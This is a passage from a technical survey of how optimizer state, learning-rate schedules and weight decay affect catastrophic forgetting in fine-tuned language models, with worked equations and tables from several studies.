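- *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares keeping and removing a training signal partway through, in models of brain recordings. Keeping the signal helped with both a fresh and an inherited state, by 0.129 and 0.114 on one dataset and by 0.201 and 0.246 on another.
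- *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combines the weights of two runs to study grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after fitting its training data. Resetting or swapping Adam's averages had only a secondary effect on the outcome.

None of these studies fine-tuned the same language model with kept and with fresh averages and compared old-task loss at equal new-task loss, which would be the most direct test. Without that test, the safest expectation is that keeping the squared-gradient average, with a decay constant of 0.999, changes the path the weights take early in training, and that much of the effect resembles a change in learning rate.

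### Continual Adam

The average of squared gradients from earlier tasks roughly indicates which weights those tasks depend on. Kang and Lee (2024) based an optimizer on this idea in *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions*. The code they had reviewed for many existing methods of learning tasks in sequence kept the weights but reset the optimizer for every task.

Their Continual Adam replaces $\hat v_t$ in Adam's denominator with an average over all tasks so far:

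$$v'_t = \frac{t\,\hat v_t + c\,v_c}{t + c}$$

Here $t$ counts the steps in the current task, $c$ counts the steps in all earlier tasks, and $v_c$ is the average squared gradient from those tasks. The average gradient starts from zero in each task. The optimizer also multiplies the update at step $t$ by $1-0.9^t$, a short warmup that begins at 10%.

Old information fades much more slowly with Continual Adam. If both stages last 10,000 steps, the weight with old gradients of 0.01 and new ones of 0.001 still moves by only about 14% of the learning rate per step at the end. Ordinary Adam would have returned to full steps by then, even at a constant of 0.999. Continual Adam stores one extra number per weight.

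Kang and Lee separated the effects of each component on 1,000 small regression tasks, ordered from most data to least. The table shows the final average error across all tasks.

| Average gradient | Average squared gradient | Short warmup | All tasks share one solution | Solutions vary around one | Solutions drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Reset | No | 2.19 | 2.93 | 23.45 |
| Reset | Reset | Yes | 0.65 | 1.12 | 18.20 |
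| Reset | Kept | No | 0.15 | 0.48 | 17.77 |
| Kept | Kept | No | 29.80 | 29.48 | 33.87 |
| Kept | Kept | Yes | 1.77 | 2.06 | 18.18 |
| Reset | Averaged over tasks | Yes | 0.10 | 0.43 | 18.08 |

Keeping the squared gradients helped a lot, but also keeping the average gradient (momentum) was far worse than resetting everything. This seems to conflict with Ruscio and colleagues, who found that inherited momentum contributed little. A likely reason is that many of these 1,000 tasks were very small, so old momentum had little time to fade. When the solutions drifted from task to task, keeping the squared gradients gave almost no benefit beyond that of the short warmup.

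On a more realistic problem, Kang and Lee fine-tuned the language model BERT to identify the meaning of words in context, treating each of 20,399 words as a task. With AdamW reset for every word, final accuracy was 61.6% and the forgetting score was 26.0. Continual AdamW raised accuracy to 78.8% and cut forgetting to 5.5. It also learned each new word slightly better, so it did not reduce forgetting by learning less. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding the full-sized first step after each reset, which an ordinary warmup would also avoid.

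The method gave little benefit on a sequence of five quite different language tasks. It also needs squared gradients from the old task, so anyone who has only the released weights would first have to estimate them by running old data through the model.

### Updating only weights with large momentum

*MoFO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the optimizer's state to choose which weights to change. At every step, its momentum-filtered optimizer computes Adam's averages as usual, then selects a fixed percentage of the weights in each weight matrix or other block, those with the largest average gradients, and updates only these. The method needs no old data and no copy of the original weights.

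A two-weight example shows the intended effect. Pretraining has left both weights at zero, the old loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, and the new loss is

$$(\theta_1-1)^2(\theta_2-1)^2$$

Moving either weight to 1 solves the new task. Adam moves both weights together toward (1, 1), where the loss on the old task is 1, while MoFO moves only one weight and ends at (1, 0), where that loss is 0.5.

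Chen and colleagues based MoFO on a link between forgetting and how far fine-tuning moves the weights. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M with Adam and with Lion, which steps by the sign of a momentum term. Both reached a similar loss on the new task, but the Adam model ended only about 20% as far from its starting weights as the Lion model and forgot less. When they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics with Adam, Lion and MoFO for up to two epochs, the models that ended further from their starting weights forgot more.

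The results of Joshi and colleagues showed, though, that distance doesn't fully predict forgetting, and MoFO may work partly for another reason. Output embeddings of absent tokens have very small average gradients, so the filter should leave most of them unchanged and prevent the drift that Adam otherwise causes.

An independent comparison supports a moderate benefit from MoFO. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, trained a 256-million-weight language model on eight kinds of text in turn. MoFO lowered the forgetting score from 12.6 to 10.9, and the model still adapted to new text almost as fast. Mixing in 0.5% old text lowered the score further, to 9.8.

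### When Adam undoes the protection

Hu and colleagues mainly study a conflict between Adam and methods that protect old tasks by shrinking gradients. These methods identify directions that matter to earlier tasks and remove a share $p$ of the gradient along them. Plain SGD then takes a step $1-p$ times as long in those directions. Adam cancels the shrinking, as it does any constant factor on the gradients, because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. The effective learning rate in the protected direction therefore rises by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. Hu and colleagues measured this factor for eight values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.8 and found it within 8% of the prediction. The cancellation is exact only if the protected direction corresponds to a single weight. In practice, each weight also receives gradients from unprotected directions,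 which keep the denominator from shrinking fully, so some protection can survive.

The half-life affects when the cancellation sets in. If the optimizer keeps its state and the constant is 0.999, the denominator still reflects the old, unshrunk gradients for hundreds of steps, so the protection works at first and then weakens. After a reset, the protection can fail from the first step.

The proposed repair sends the shrunken gradient only to Adam's average gradient and computes the average squared gradient from the original one. The researchers tested all four combinations on the eight kinds of text:

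| Gradient used for the average | Gradient used for the squared average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12.6 |
| Original | Shrunken | 12.1 |
| Shrunken | Shrunken | 11.0 |
| Shrunken | Original | 9.1 |

In a harder version, the new tasks depended heavily on the protected directions. Standard projection methods, which feed the shrunken gradient to both averages, scored between 12.5 and 12.8, barely better than the 13.2 of a model with no protection. Separating the two averages made things worse on its own, at 14.1. It reached 9.4 only with an added rule that weakens the protection when much of the new gradient lies in the protected directions. The strength of the protection therefore has to suit the task as well.

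### A slower average

Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, gave AdamW a second momentum with a much longer memory. The usual average gradient $\hat m_t$ stays, and the optimizer adds a slow average $n_t$, multiplied by a constant $k$ that works well between 4 and 10:

$$n_t = \beta_3 n_{t-1} + (1-\beta_3)g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t + k\,n_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_t\right)$$

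With $\beta_3 = 0.9999$, a gradient's weight in the moving average halves about every 6,900 steps. Raising AdamW's own momentum constant did not work because it made the optimizer respond too slowly to recent gradients.

To measure forgetting, the researchers trained a model with one batch of text held out of the training data. They then resumed training from different checkpoints, inserted the batch once, and tracked the loss on it. Under AdamW, the loss dropped sharply and soon climbed back. Under AdEMAMix, it dropped more gradually and rose more slowly, and the batch still had a larger effect at the end of training than it did under AdamW. With both optimizers, the model retained batches inserted late in training better than those inserted early.

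This test concerns single batches in a continuous run on one mixture of text, so it does not show that AdEMAMix protects a pretrained model during fine-tuning. If the slow average starts from zero, it reaches only about 1% of its full size after 100 steps, and even multiplied by 10 it adds little to the ordinary momentum. If it carries over from pretraining, 90% of it remains after 1,000 steps and keeps pushing the weights in the old direction. That could preserve earlier abilities or interfere with learning the new task. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that such a long memory can be a problem when the data change suddenly.

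## Learning rates in fine-tuning and learning-rate decay in pretraining

Fine-tuning with a low learning rate usually causes less forgetting than fine-tuning with a high one, even when both runs fit the new data equally well. Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining seems to have the opposite effect. Most pretraining runs end with the learning rate falling to a small fraction of its peak, and models trained this way tend to forget more during fine-tuning. The evidence for this comes mostly from small models, and their limited capacity may explain part of the effect.

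### Reaching the same loss with large and small steps

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with helpful and harmless answers. After a 20-step warmup, they held the learning rate constant so that differences in schedule could not affect the comparison. Each run ended when the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving or after 30,000 steps. Throughout, they tracked the training loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

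All four models lost accuracy, and at the same training loss, runs with higher learning rates had lost more. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, accuracy fell quickly at first, then stayed nearly level as the training loss kept falling.

The researchers chose training loss because they wanted to compare models that had solved the same optimization problem equally well. Two models with the same training loss can still differ on new conversations, so the experiment does not show which learning rate makes the best assistant. None of the six tests measures refusal.

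Rofin and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning turned the models' internal representations. Each layer of a model produces a vector for every token it reads. Over many tokens, these vectors vary most along a certain set of $k$ directions, which the researchers found before and after fine-tuning. The mean principal angle between the two sets is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{tuned}}^\top\right)$$

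where the rows of each $Q$ are the $k$ directions and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. The angle is zero if both sets span the same space and 90 degrees if the spaces are perpendicular. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. For Gemma 3, the team repeated the measurement with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a layer's activity into more interpretable features, and the two measures rose almost in lockstep.

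### Why small steps disturb less

Most of the difference in angle arose early in fine-tuning, so Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 steps. For each step, they tested the model at several points between the old weights and the new ones. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the old weights, but the loss fell less in the second half of a step than in the first.

If $\ell(\alpha)$ is the loss after a step of size $\alpha$, the drift paid for each unit of loss reduction is proportional to

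$$\frac{\alpha}{\ell(0)-\ell(\alpha)}$$

The ratio of drift to loss reduction rises with the step size $\alpha$ whenever the loss curve bends upward. Suppose a step lowers the loss by $\alpha - \alpha^2/2$, so that the best step has size 1, and the drift equals the step size.

| Step size | Fall in loss | Drift per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 4 |

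A run with large steps therefore accumulates more drift before reaching the same loss. This conclusion comes from summing the drift of each step, which overstates the total if later steps partly undo earlier ones.

The ratio also has a lower limit, which is 1 in this example, so beyond some point smaller steps bring no further benefit. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports this in models with six million weights, fine-tuned to a fixed loss on Spanish text. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting at first, but at very low rates, halving it doubled the number of steps needed without reducing forgetting further.

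Step size also affects forgetting in a model simple enough to inspect weight by weight. Rofin and colleagues used a network that predicts a number from 100 features, where each feature's coefficient is the product of two weights. To simulate pretraining, they started the network with nonzero coefficients on one block of features. They then trained it on a task that depended on a different but overlapping block. The task had fewer examples than features, so many sets of coefficients could fit it. Runs with large and small steps all reached nearly zero training loss, but large steps erased much of what the network had stored in features used only in the simulated pretraining, while small steps left the network close to where it began. This agrees with earlier theory that SGD with large steps behaves, in such networks, as if the starting weights had been smaller.

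### Low rates on realistic tasks

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested low learning rates on two specialized tasks. This is a different team from the Lin group that compared SGD with AdamW. In one task, MedCalc, the model works out a clinical score or measurement from a patient's notes. MedCalc has about 10,000 training examples with worked reasoning. The table gives percentages for MedCalc and for general ability, which the team measured with tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

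| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on the medical task but lost 31 fewer points of general ability. Gemma did better on both at the lower rate. The average medical scores alone would slightly favor the higher rate. That rate is not extreme, and Lin and colleagues point out that many earlier reports of severe forgetting used rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002.

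Their theory gives a reason for the pattern. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, they show that the rise in the old loss is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the effective step size (not weight decay here) and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so even tiny steps do not guarantee zero forgetting. The constants are larger when the new data contain many "hard" tokens, meaning tokens to which the model gave a low probability. If $s$ is the number of hard tokens per example, the largest step that keeps forgetting within a given limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$. An example with four times as many hard tokens would halve it.

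These are upper limits, so a run may forget much less. But one prediction did hold on the second task, ESCI, which asks the model to sort products by how well they match a shopping search. When the training answers contained only the label, with no written reasoning and therefore few hard tokens, a learning rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001 on both new and old abilities.

Lin and colleagues also tried giving hard tokens less weight in the loss. At the higher learning rate on MedCalc, this raised average general ability from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score by 1.7 points. Training with the ordinary loss at the lower rate kept far more general ability, so the learning rate mattered more than the change to the loss.

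### Raising the rate as the loss falls

Low learning rates do worse when the new material is unfamiliar. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and then gave the models multiple-choice questions. They measured forgetting as the average percentage-point change on four general benchmarks. They call their own method FINCH.

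| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, change in general ability | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Standard, low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Less weight on hard tokens | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
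| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models gained only about half as much new knowledge. Giving hard tokens less weight did even worse, as one would expect when the hard tokens are the names and facts to be learned.

FINCH changes the learning rate during the run according to the current loss. Its basis is a limit on how much one SGD step can raise the old loss:

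$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}} + C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The proof has two main steps. First, a small SGD step changes the log-probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the step's length, which is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. Second, the gradient comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, and a standard inequality bounds that gap, and therefore the gradient's length, in terms of the square root of the loss.

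To keep the main term of the limit equal at every step, the learning rate has to be

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}}}$$

where the constant $\kappa$ sets the overall scale. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises from half of $\kappa$ to twice $\kappa$. In practice, Prashant and colleagues use a running average of the loss and cap the rate at 0.00005.

The formula gives only an upper bound on forgetting, and its proof covers SGD, while the experiments used AdamW. The second step of the proof applies only weakly to AdamW, which divides out the size of the gradients, so a batch with a high loss and large gradients need not produce a longer step. FINCH may work mainly because of its timing. It keeps steps short at the beginning, when the loss is highest, which is also when Rofin and colleagues saw most of the drift. If so, FINCH resembles a long warmup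 whose length adapts to the data. Comparing it with a rising schedule that ignores the loss would show how much using the loss contributes.

Over three tasks and two models, the average changes in general ability added up to a loss of 61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and 3.9 points with FINCH. The team selected each baseline's checkpoint by its score on the new task alone, which favors settings with heavy forgetting, so FINCH's advantage would probably be smaller over a baseline tuned for both the new task and general ability. After Qwen was fine-tuned with FINCH on the invented authors, its stated confidence matched its accuracy less well than before, though standard fine-tuning did more damage.

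Mixing in text like the pretraining data can also limit forgetting at high learning rates. *Forgetting in Language Models* had small models generate text resembling their pretraining data and added it to the fine-tuning batches. The models could then be fine-tuned at a high learning rate, and so in less time, with little forgetting.

### Catastrophic overtraining

How much a model forgets also depends on its condition when fine-tuning begins. Longer pretraining normally produces a better base model, but in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where it led to a worse model after fine-tuning, which they called catastrophic overtraining.

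"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" took checkpoints from one pretraining run of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, using the learning rate that gave that checkpoint the best instruction following. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token model, and 2% lower on science questions, which put it at about the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. When the checkpoints were instead trained to answer questions about images, the new skill kept improving with longer pretraining, but some older abilities got worse. The paper found no catastrophic overtraining in models with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

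Later checkpoints from a single pretraining run have seen more data, but their learning rate has also fallen further. To remove this second difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The models with more pretraining were still more fragile. Their loss on pretraining text rose more when the same amount of random noise was added to their weights, and when they were fine-tuned at the same learning rate. The gains from longer pretraining outweighed this fragility only up to a certain point, which came earlier with higher fine-tuning learning rates.

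Choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model helped only sometimes. In models with 30 million weights, very long pretraining still worsened the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two datasets, it eventually worsened the loss on the new task too.

Springer and colleagues derived the same behavior in a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the pretraining loss by about $\sigma^2$. But it also gives noise in the weights a new way to do harm. If the network has $d$ inputs and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

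$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$, a feature of strength 2 can lower the noisy network's loss by as much as 3, while a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.04. Long pretraining adds mostly weak features, so eventually each new feature adds more loss through fragility than it removes. This network is trained without learning-rate decay, so decay cannot be the only cause of overtraining.

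### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin and colleagues nevertheless attribute much of the fragility in real language models to learning-rate decay. Their argument starts from gradient descent on a parabola $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where one step with learning rate $\eta$ takes $x$ to $(1-\eta h)\,x$. The distance from the minimum shrinks only if the curvature $h$ is below $2/\eta$. Above that, each step overshoots by more than the last, so gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum.

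Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they trained networks with ordinary gradient descent, sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises that level from 200 to 2,000. These exact numbers don't apply to language models, which are trained with AdamW on small random batches, but sharpness could still rise as the learning rate falls.

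To check, Rofin and colleagues examined public checkpoints from the pretraining of five language models. Computing the true sharpness of such large models is impractical, so they added tiny random numbers to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, where they could compute both, this estimate closely followed the true sharpness.

Estimated sharpness rose during pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowers it only at the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate fell. The researchers then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for 500 steps each. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. In SmolLM3, forgetting and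 the rotation of internal representations both increased suddenly at the point where the decay began.

A more direct test failed. The team resumed SmolLM3's pretraining from an earlier checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed nearly the same course in both runs and even declined slightly. They suspect that 2,000 steps were too few, or that using a different dataset from the original one disturbed the result, and they say that they cannot claim a causal link. The controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues are also awkward for this account, because all those models finished at a learning rate of zero and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. (Longer runs do spend more steps at low rates, which might give sharpness more time to grow.)

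Quantization, which rounds a trained model's weights to fewer bits, provides evidence without fine-tuning. It disturbs the weights much as random noise does, so it should degrade a sharper model more. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, which found that quantization error grows as the learning rate decays.

### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues provide the causal evidence that public checkpoints cannot. They pretrained many small models that differed only in the learning-rate plan or the optimizer, then compared the learning-forgetting frontiers of the fine-tuned models. In models with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code, these changes to the learning rate reduced forgetting:

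- **A higher peak rate.** The frontier improved steadily up to the highest rate they tried, ten times the one that gave the best base model.
- **A shorter decay.** Under a warmup-stable-decay plan, letting the rate fall over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best base model. The best frontier came from the shortest decay they tried, 5%.

In an earlier workshop version, they also compared warmup-stable-decay with the usual cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate throughout pretraining. Warmup-stable-decay gave the better frontier. A lower learning rate also weakens AdamW's weight decay, so some of these differences may not come from step size alone.

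The third approach they tested was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method behind the flat-region models described earlier in this report. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta)$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the change allowed. Its advantage over AdamW grew as pretraining went from 12 to 192 billion tokens. SAM learns a little more slowly, so its models might have forgotten less merely because they were less thoroughly trained. But they also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss.

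SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation for pretraining. Using it only while the learning rate decays kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues tested this at a larger scale with OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens as the learning rate decayed, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The SAM model scored slightly lower on the base benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning to the same loss as the AdamW model, it had forgotten 31% less on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions, but no less on music data. After 4-bit quantization, the SAM model lost 40% less benchmark performance than the AdamW model.

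The team also tested whether curvature explains the results. In the 60-million-weight models, both SAM and higher peak learning rates lowered the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. The team estimated forgetting by multiplying this curvature by half the squared distance the weights moved. The estimate was usually too high, and its errors grew with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning rates. Curvature therefore helps explain which models forget more, but it poorly predicts how much a heavily pretrained model will forget.

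### Limited capacity

Overtrained models may instead forget more because they have little storage capacity left. According to *Forgetting in Language Models*, transformers can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. Compute-optimal training uses about 7 to 20 tokens per weight, but developers who want small, cheap models sometimes use as many as 60,000. A model with no capacity left has to overwrite something to learn anything new, whatever its learning rate.

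In the Spanish experiment described earlier, the researchers also varied the strength of the penalty on changed predictions. Under a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot severely. Small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target under a strong penalty. Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. A small model could not reach a low loss on both languages even when trained on both from the start.

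Capacity thus limits what any optimizer can achieve, but several results show that models often forget more than that limit requires. Rofin and colleagues trained the same base model to the same loss at different learning rates and saw different amounts of forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* pretrained models of equal size to equal loss at different learning rates, and the models with higher pretraining rates forgot less, with or without the penalty.

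Capacity also cannot by itself explain why longer pretraining sometimes gives a worse final model. The OLMo-1B checkpoints at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens have the same number of weights, so any combination of old and new abilities that fits into one also fits into the other. The later checkpoint could in principle have matched the earlier one after fine-tuning, and its failure to do so must come from the path that training took. Capacity can, however, explain a larger rise in the old loss during fine-tuning, because a model that has stored more can forget more.

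The sudden change in SmolLM3 is harder to interpret. Loss usually falls quickly when the learning rate decays, so the model may have been storing more of its training data while its loss landscape became sharper. One could separate the two explanations by continuing the run on its original data, with and without decay, and comparing forgetting at equal pretraining loss.

Neither explanation establishes how far the problem extends to larger models. OLMo-1B showed catastrophic overtraining beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. If the threshold depends on tokens per weight, a model with seven billion weights would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, which would explain why Springer and colleagues saw no sign of overtraining at 3 trillion. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would also be below the threshold, at about 1,900 per weight. But the threshold probably also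 depends on the learning-rate schedule and on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, so this ratio is at best a rough guide.

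## Weight decay and the fading of early training

AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which also shrinks what earlier updates contributed to that weight. Over a long pretraining run, the contribution of the first updates can almost disappear. A typical fine-tuning run shrinks the old weights by only about a thousandth. Weight decay can therefore help explain why a model loses material from early in pretraining, but it can't explain much of the forgetting in fine-tuning. The decay used in pretraining also affects how easily the finished model learns new tasks.

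### The weights as a sum of past updates

AdamW's rule, given at the start of this report, is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the averaged gradient divided by its typical size. Two steps give

$$\theta_2 = (1-\eta_1\lambda)(1-\eta_0\lambda)\,\theta_0 - (1-\eta_1\lambda)\,\eta_0 a_0 - \eta_1 a_1$$

The second step shrinks the first update along with the starting weights. After $T$ steps, the weights are

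$$\theta_T = r_{0,T}\,\theta_0 - \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} r_{s+1,T}\,\eta_s a_s, \qquad r_{s,T} = \prod_{j=s}^{T-1}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

Each past update thus counts in proportion to the product of $1-\eta_j\lambda$ over all the steps that came after it. With a constant learning rate, $n$ later steps multiply an update by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-n\eta\lambda}$$

The timescale of this fading is $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. An update keeps 37% of its direct weight after one timescale and 5% after three.

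Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, pointed out that the weights are therefore a moving average, much like Adam's averages of gradients. With $\alpha = \eta\lambda$, the rule becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t + \alpha\left(-\frac{a_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

so the weights average the updates, scaled by $1/\lambda$, over roughly the last $1/\alpha$ steps. Choosing the decay amounts to choosing how much of the training data the final weights average over. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet and a language model with 124 million weights on a quarter, half and all of a web-text collection. The best weight decay fell as the amount of data grew, but the best timescale, counted in passes over the data, stayed roughly constant.

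### Pretraining and fine-tuning compared

The same decay setting has very different effects in the two stages, because fine-tuning is shorter and uses a lower learning rate.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Timescale, steps | about 33,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Length of run, steps | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the earliest contribution left at the end | 5% | 99.9% |

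In the fine-tuning column, the earliest contribution is the pretrained model itself. Almost all of it remains after such a run, so any forgetting must come from the new updates.

The timescale depends on both the weight decay value and how the optimizer applies it. According to *Weight Decay May Matter More than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025), one common version of AdamW does not multiply the decay setting by the learning rate, so a value of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at each step.

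### How a falling learning rate changes the average

Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate over time. This makes late updates smaller, and early ones survive better because later steps shrink them less. The table below shows the share of the total weight on updates that goes to each quarter of two 100,000-step runs, ignoring warmup. Both runs use a weight decay of 0.1 and start at a learning rate of 0.0003. The figures are rounded.

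| Updates from | Constant learning rate | Linear fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 6% | 27% |
| Second quarter | 12% | 33% |
| Third quarter | 26% | 29% |
| Last quarter | 56% | 12% |

With the linear fall, the very first update keeps 22% of its direct weight instead of 5%.

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) use this flatter average to explain why lowering the learning rate linearly to zero gives a lower loss than the common practice of stopping at a tenth of the peak rate. Each update contains noise from its batch, and averaging over more updates cancels more of it. In their experiments, a model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss when trained on 80 tokens per weight with the rate falling to zero than when trained on 200 tokens per weight with the rate falling to a tenth of its peak.

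They concede that this view of training ignores how each update depends on the current weights, and therefore on the updates before it. A more even average also doesn't guarantee less forgetting in fine-tuning, since Rofin and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise as the learning rate falls.

### Benchmark questions inserted into training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested whether forgetting follows this arithmetic by checking whether a model trained on test questions during pretraining still has an unfair advantage on them at the end. In one experiment, they trained a model with 124 million weights and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, some of them 144 times, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into the run. The model still did better on these questions than on similar ones it had never seen after another 2.5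 billion tokens, but not after 12.5 billion.

To isolate the effect of weight decay, they started from the model just after the insertions and continued training at four decay settings. Higher decay caused faster forgetting. Tracking the loss of the questions took 62,500 steps at the lowest setting, 0.1, but only 120 at the highest. At all four settings, the model forgot faster than the product of shrink factors predicts.

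They repeated the test on a larger open model, OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights. Starting from a checkpoint partway through its pretraining, they inserted four benchmarks four times each, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining training, removed 87% of that gain. The remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two. A constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 would leave 47% of an update's direct weight after 25,000 steps. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to that weight, but the gain shrank by more than the weight would, which is consistent with the results from the small model.

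Other experiments by the same team show that shrinkage is only part of the cause:

- **Training without weight decay.** The small model still forgot most of what it had gained from the inserted questions, only somewhat more slowly. A small but statistically significant advantage remained at the point where the ordinary run had lost it entirely.
- **Repeating the same text.** When the later training cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, forgetting leveled off and the model kept part of its advantage. Weight decay shrinks old updates just as much in this case, so the new text must have caused the rest of the forgetting.

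Kosson and colleagues describe a mechanism that could connect the two effects. With AdamW, the size of a weight matrix settles where shrinkage and new updates balance. At that point, the matrix's size is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, and each step changes it by a fraction proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Higher decay therefore makes each new update larger relative to the existing weights, so new data overwrite old data faster. Without decay, the weights of many layers keep growing, and each step changes them by a shrinking fraction. That would explain why forgetting continues without weight decay but slows down.

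### Estimates for large models

Bordt and colleagues could not repeat the experiment over a full-scale pretraining run, so they calculated the shrinkage from published learning rates and decay settings. For OLMo-7B, the direct contribution of the first 40% of training falls to about zero by the end. For Llama 3 405B, the same is true of the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods. In the 124-million-weight model, by contrast, even the random starting weights contributed a little at the end.

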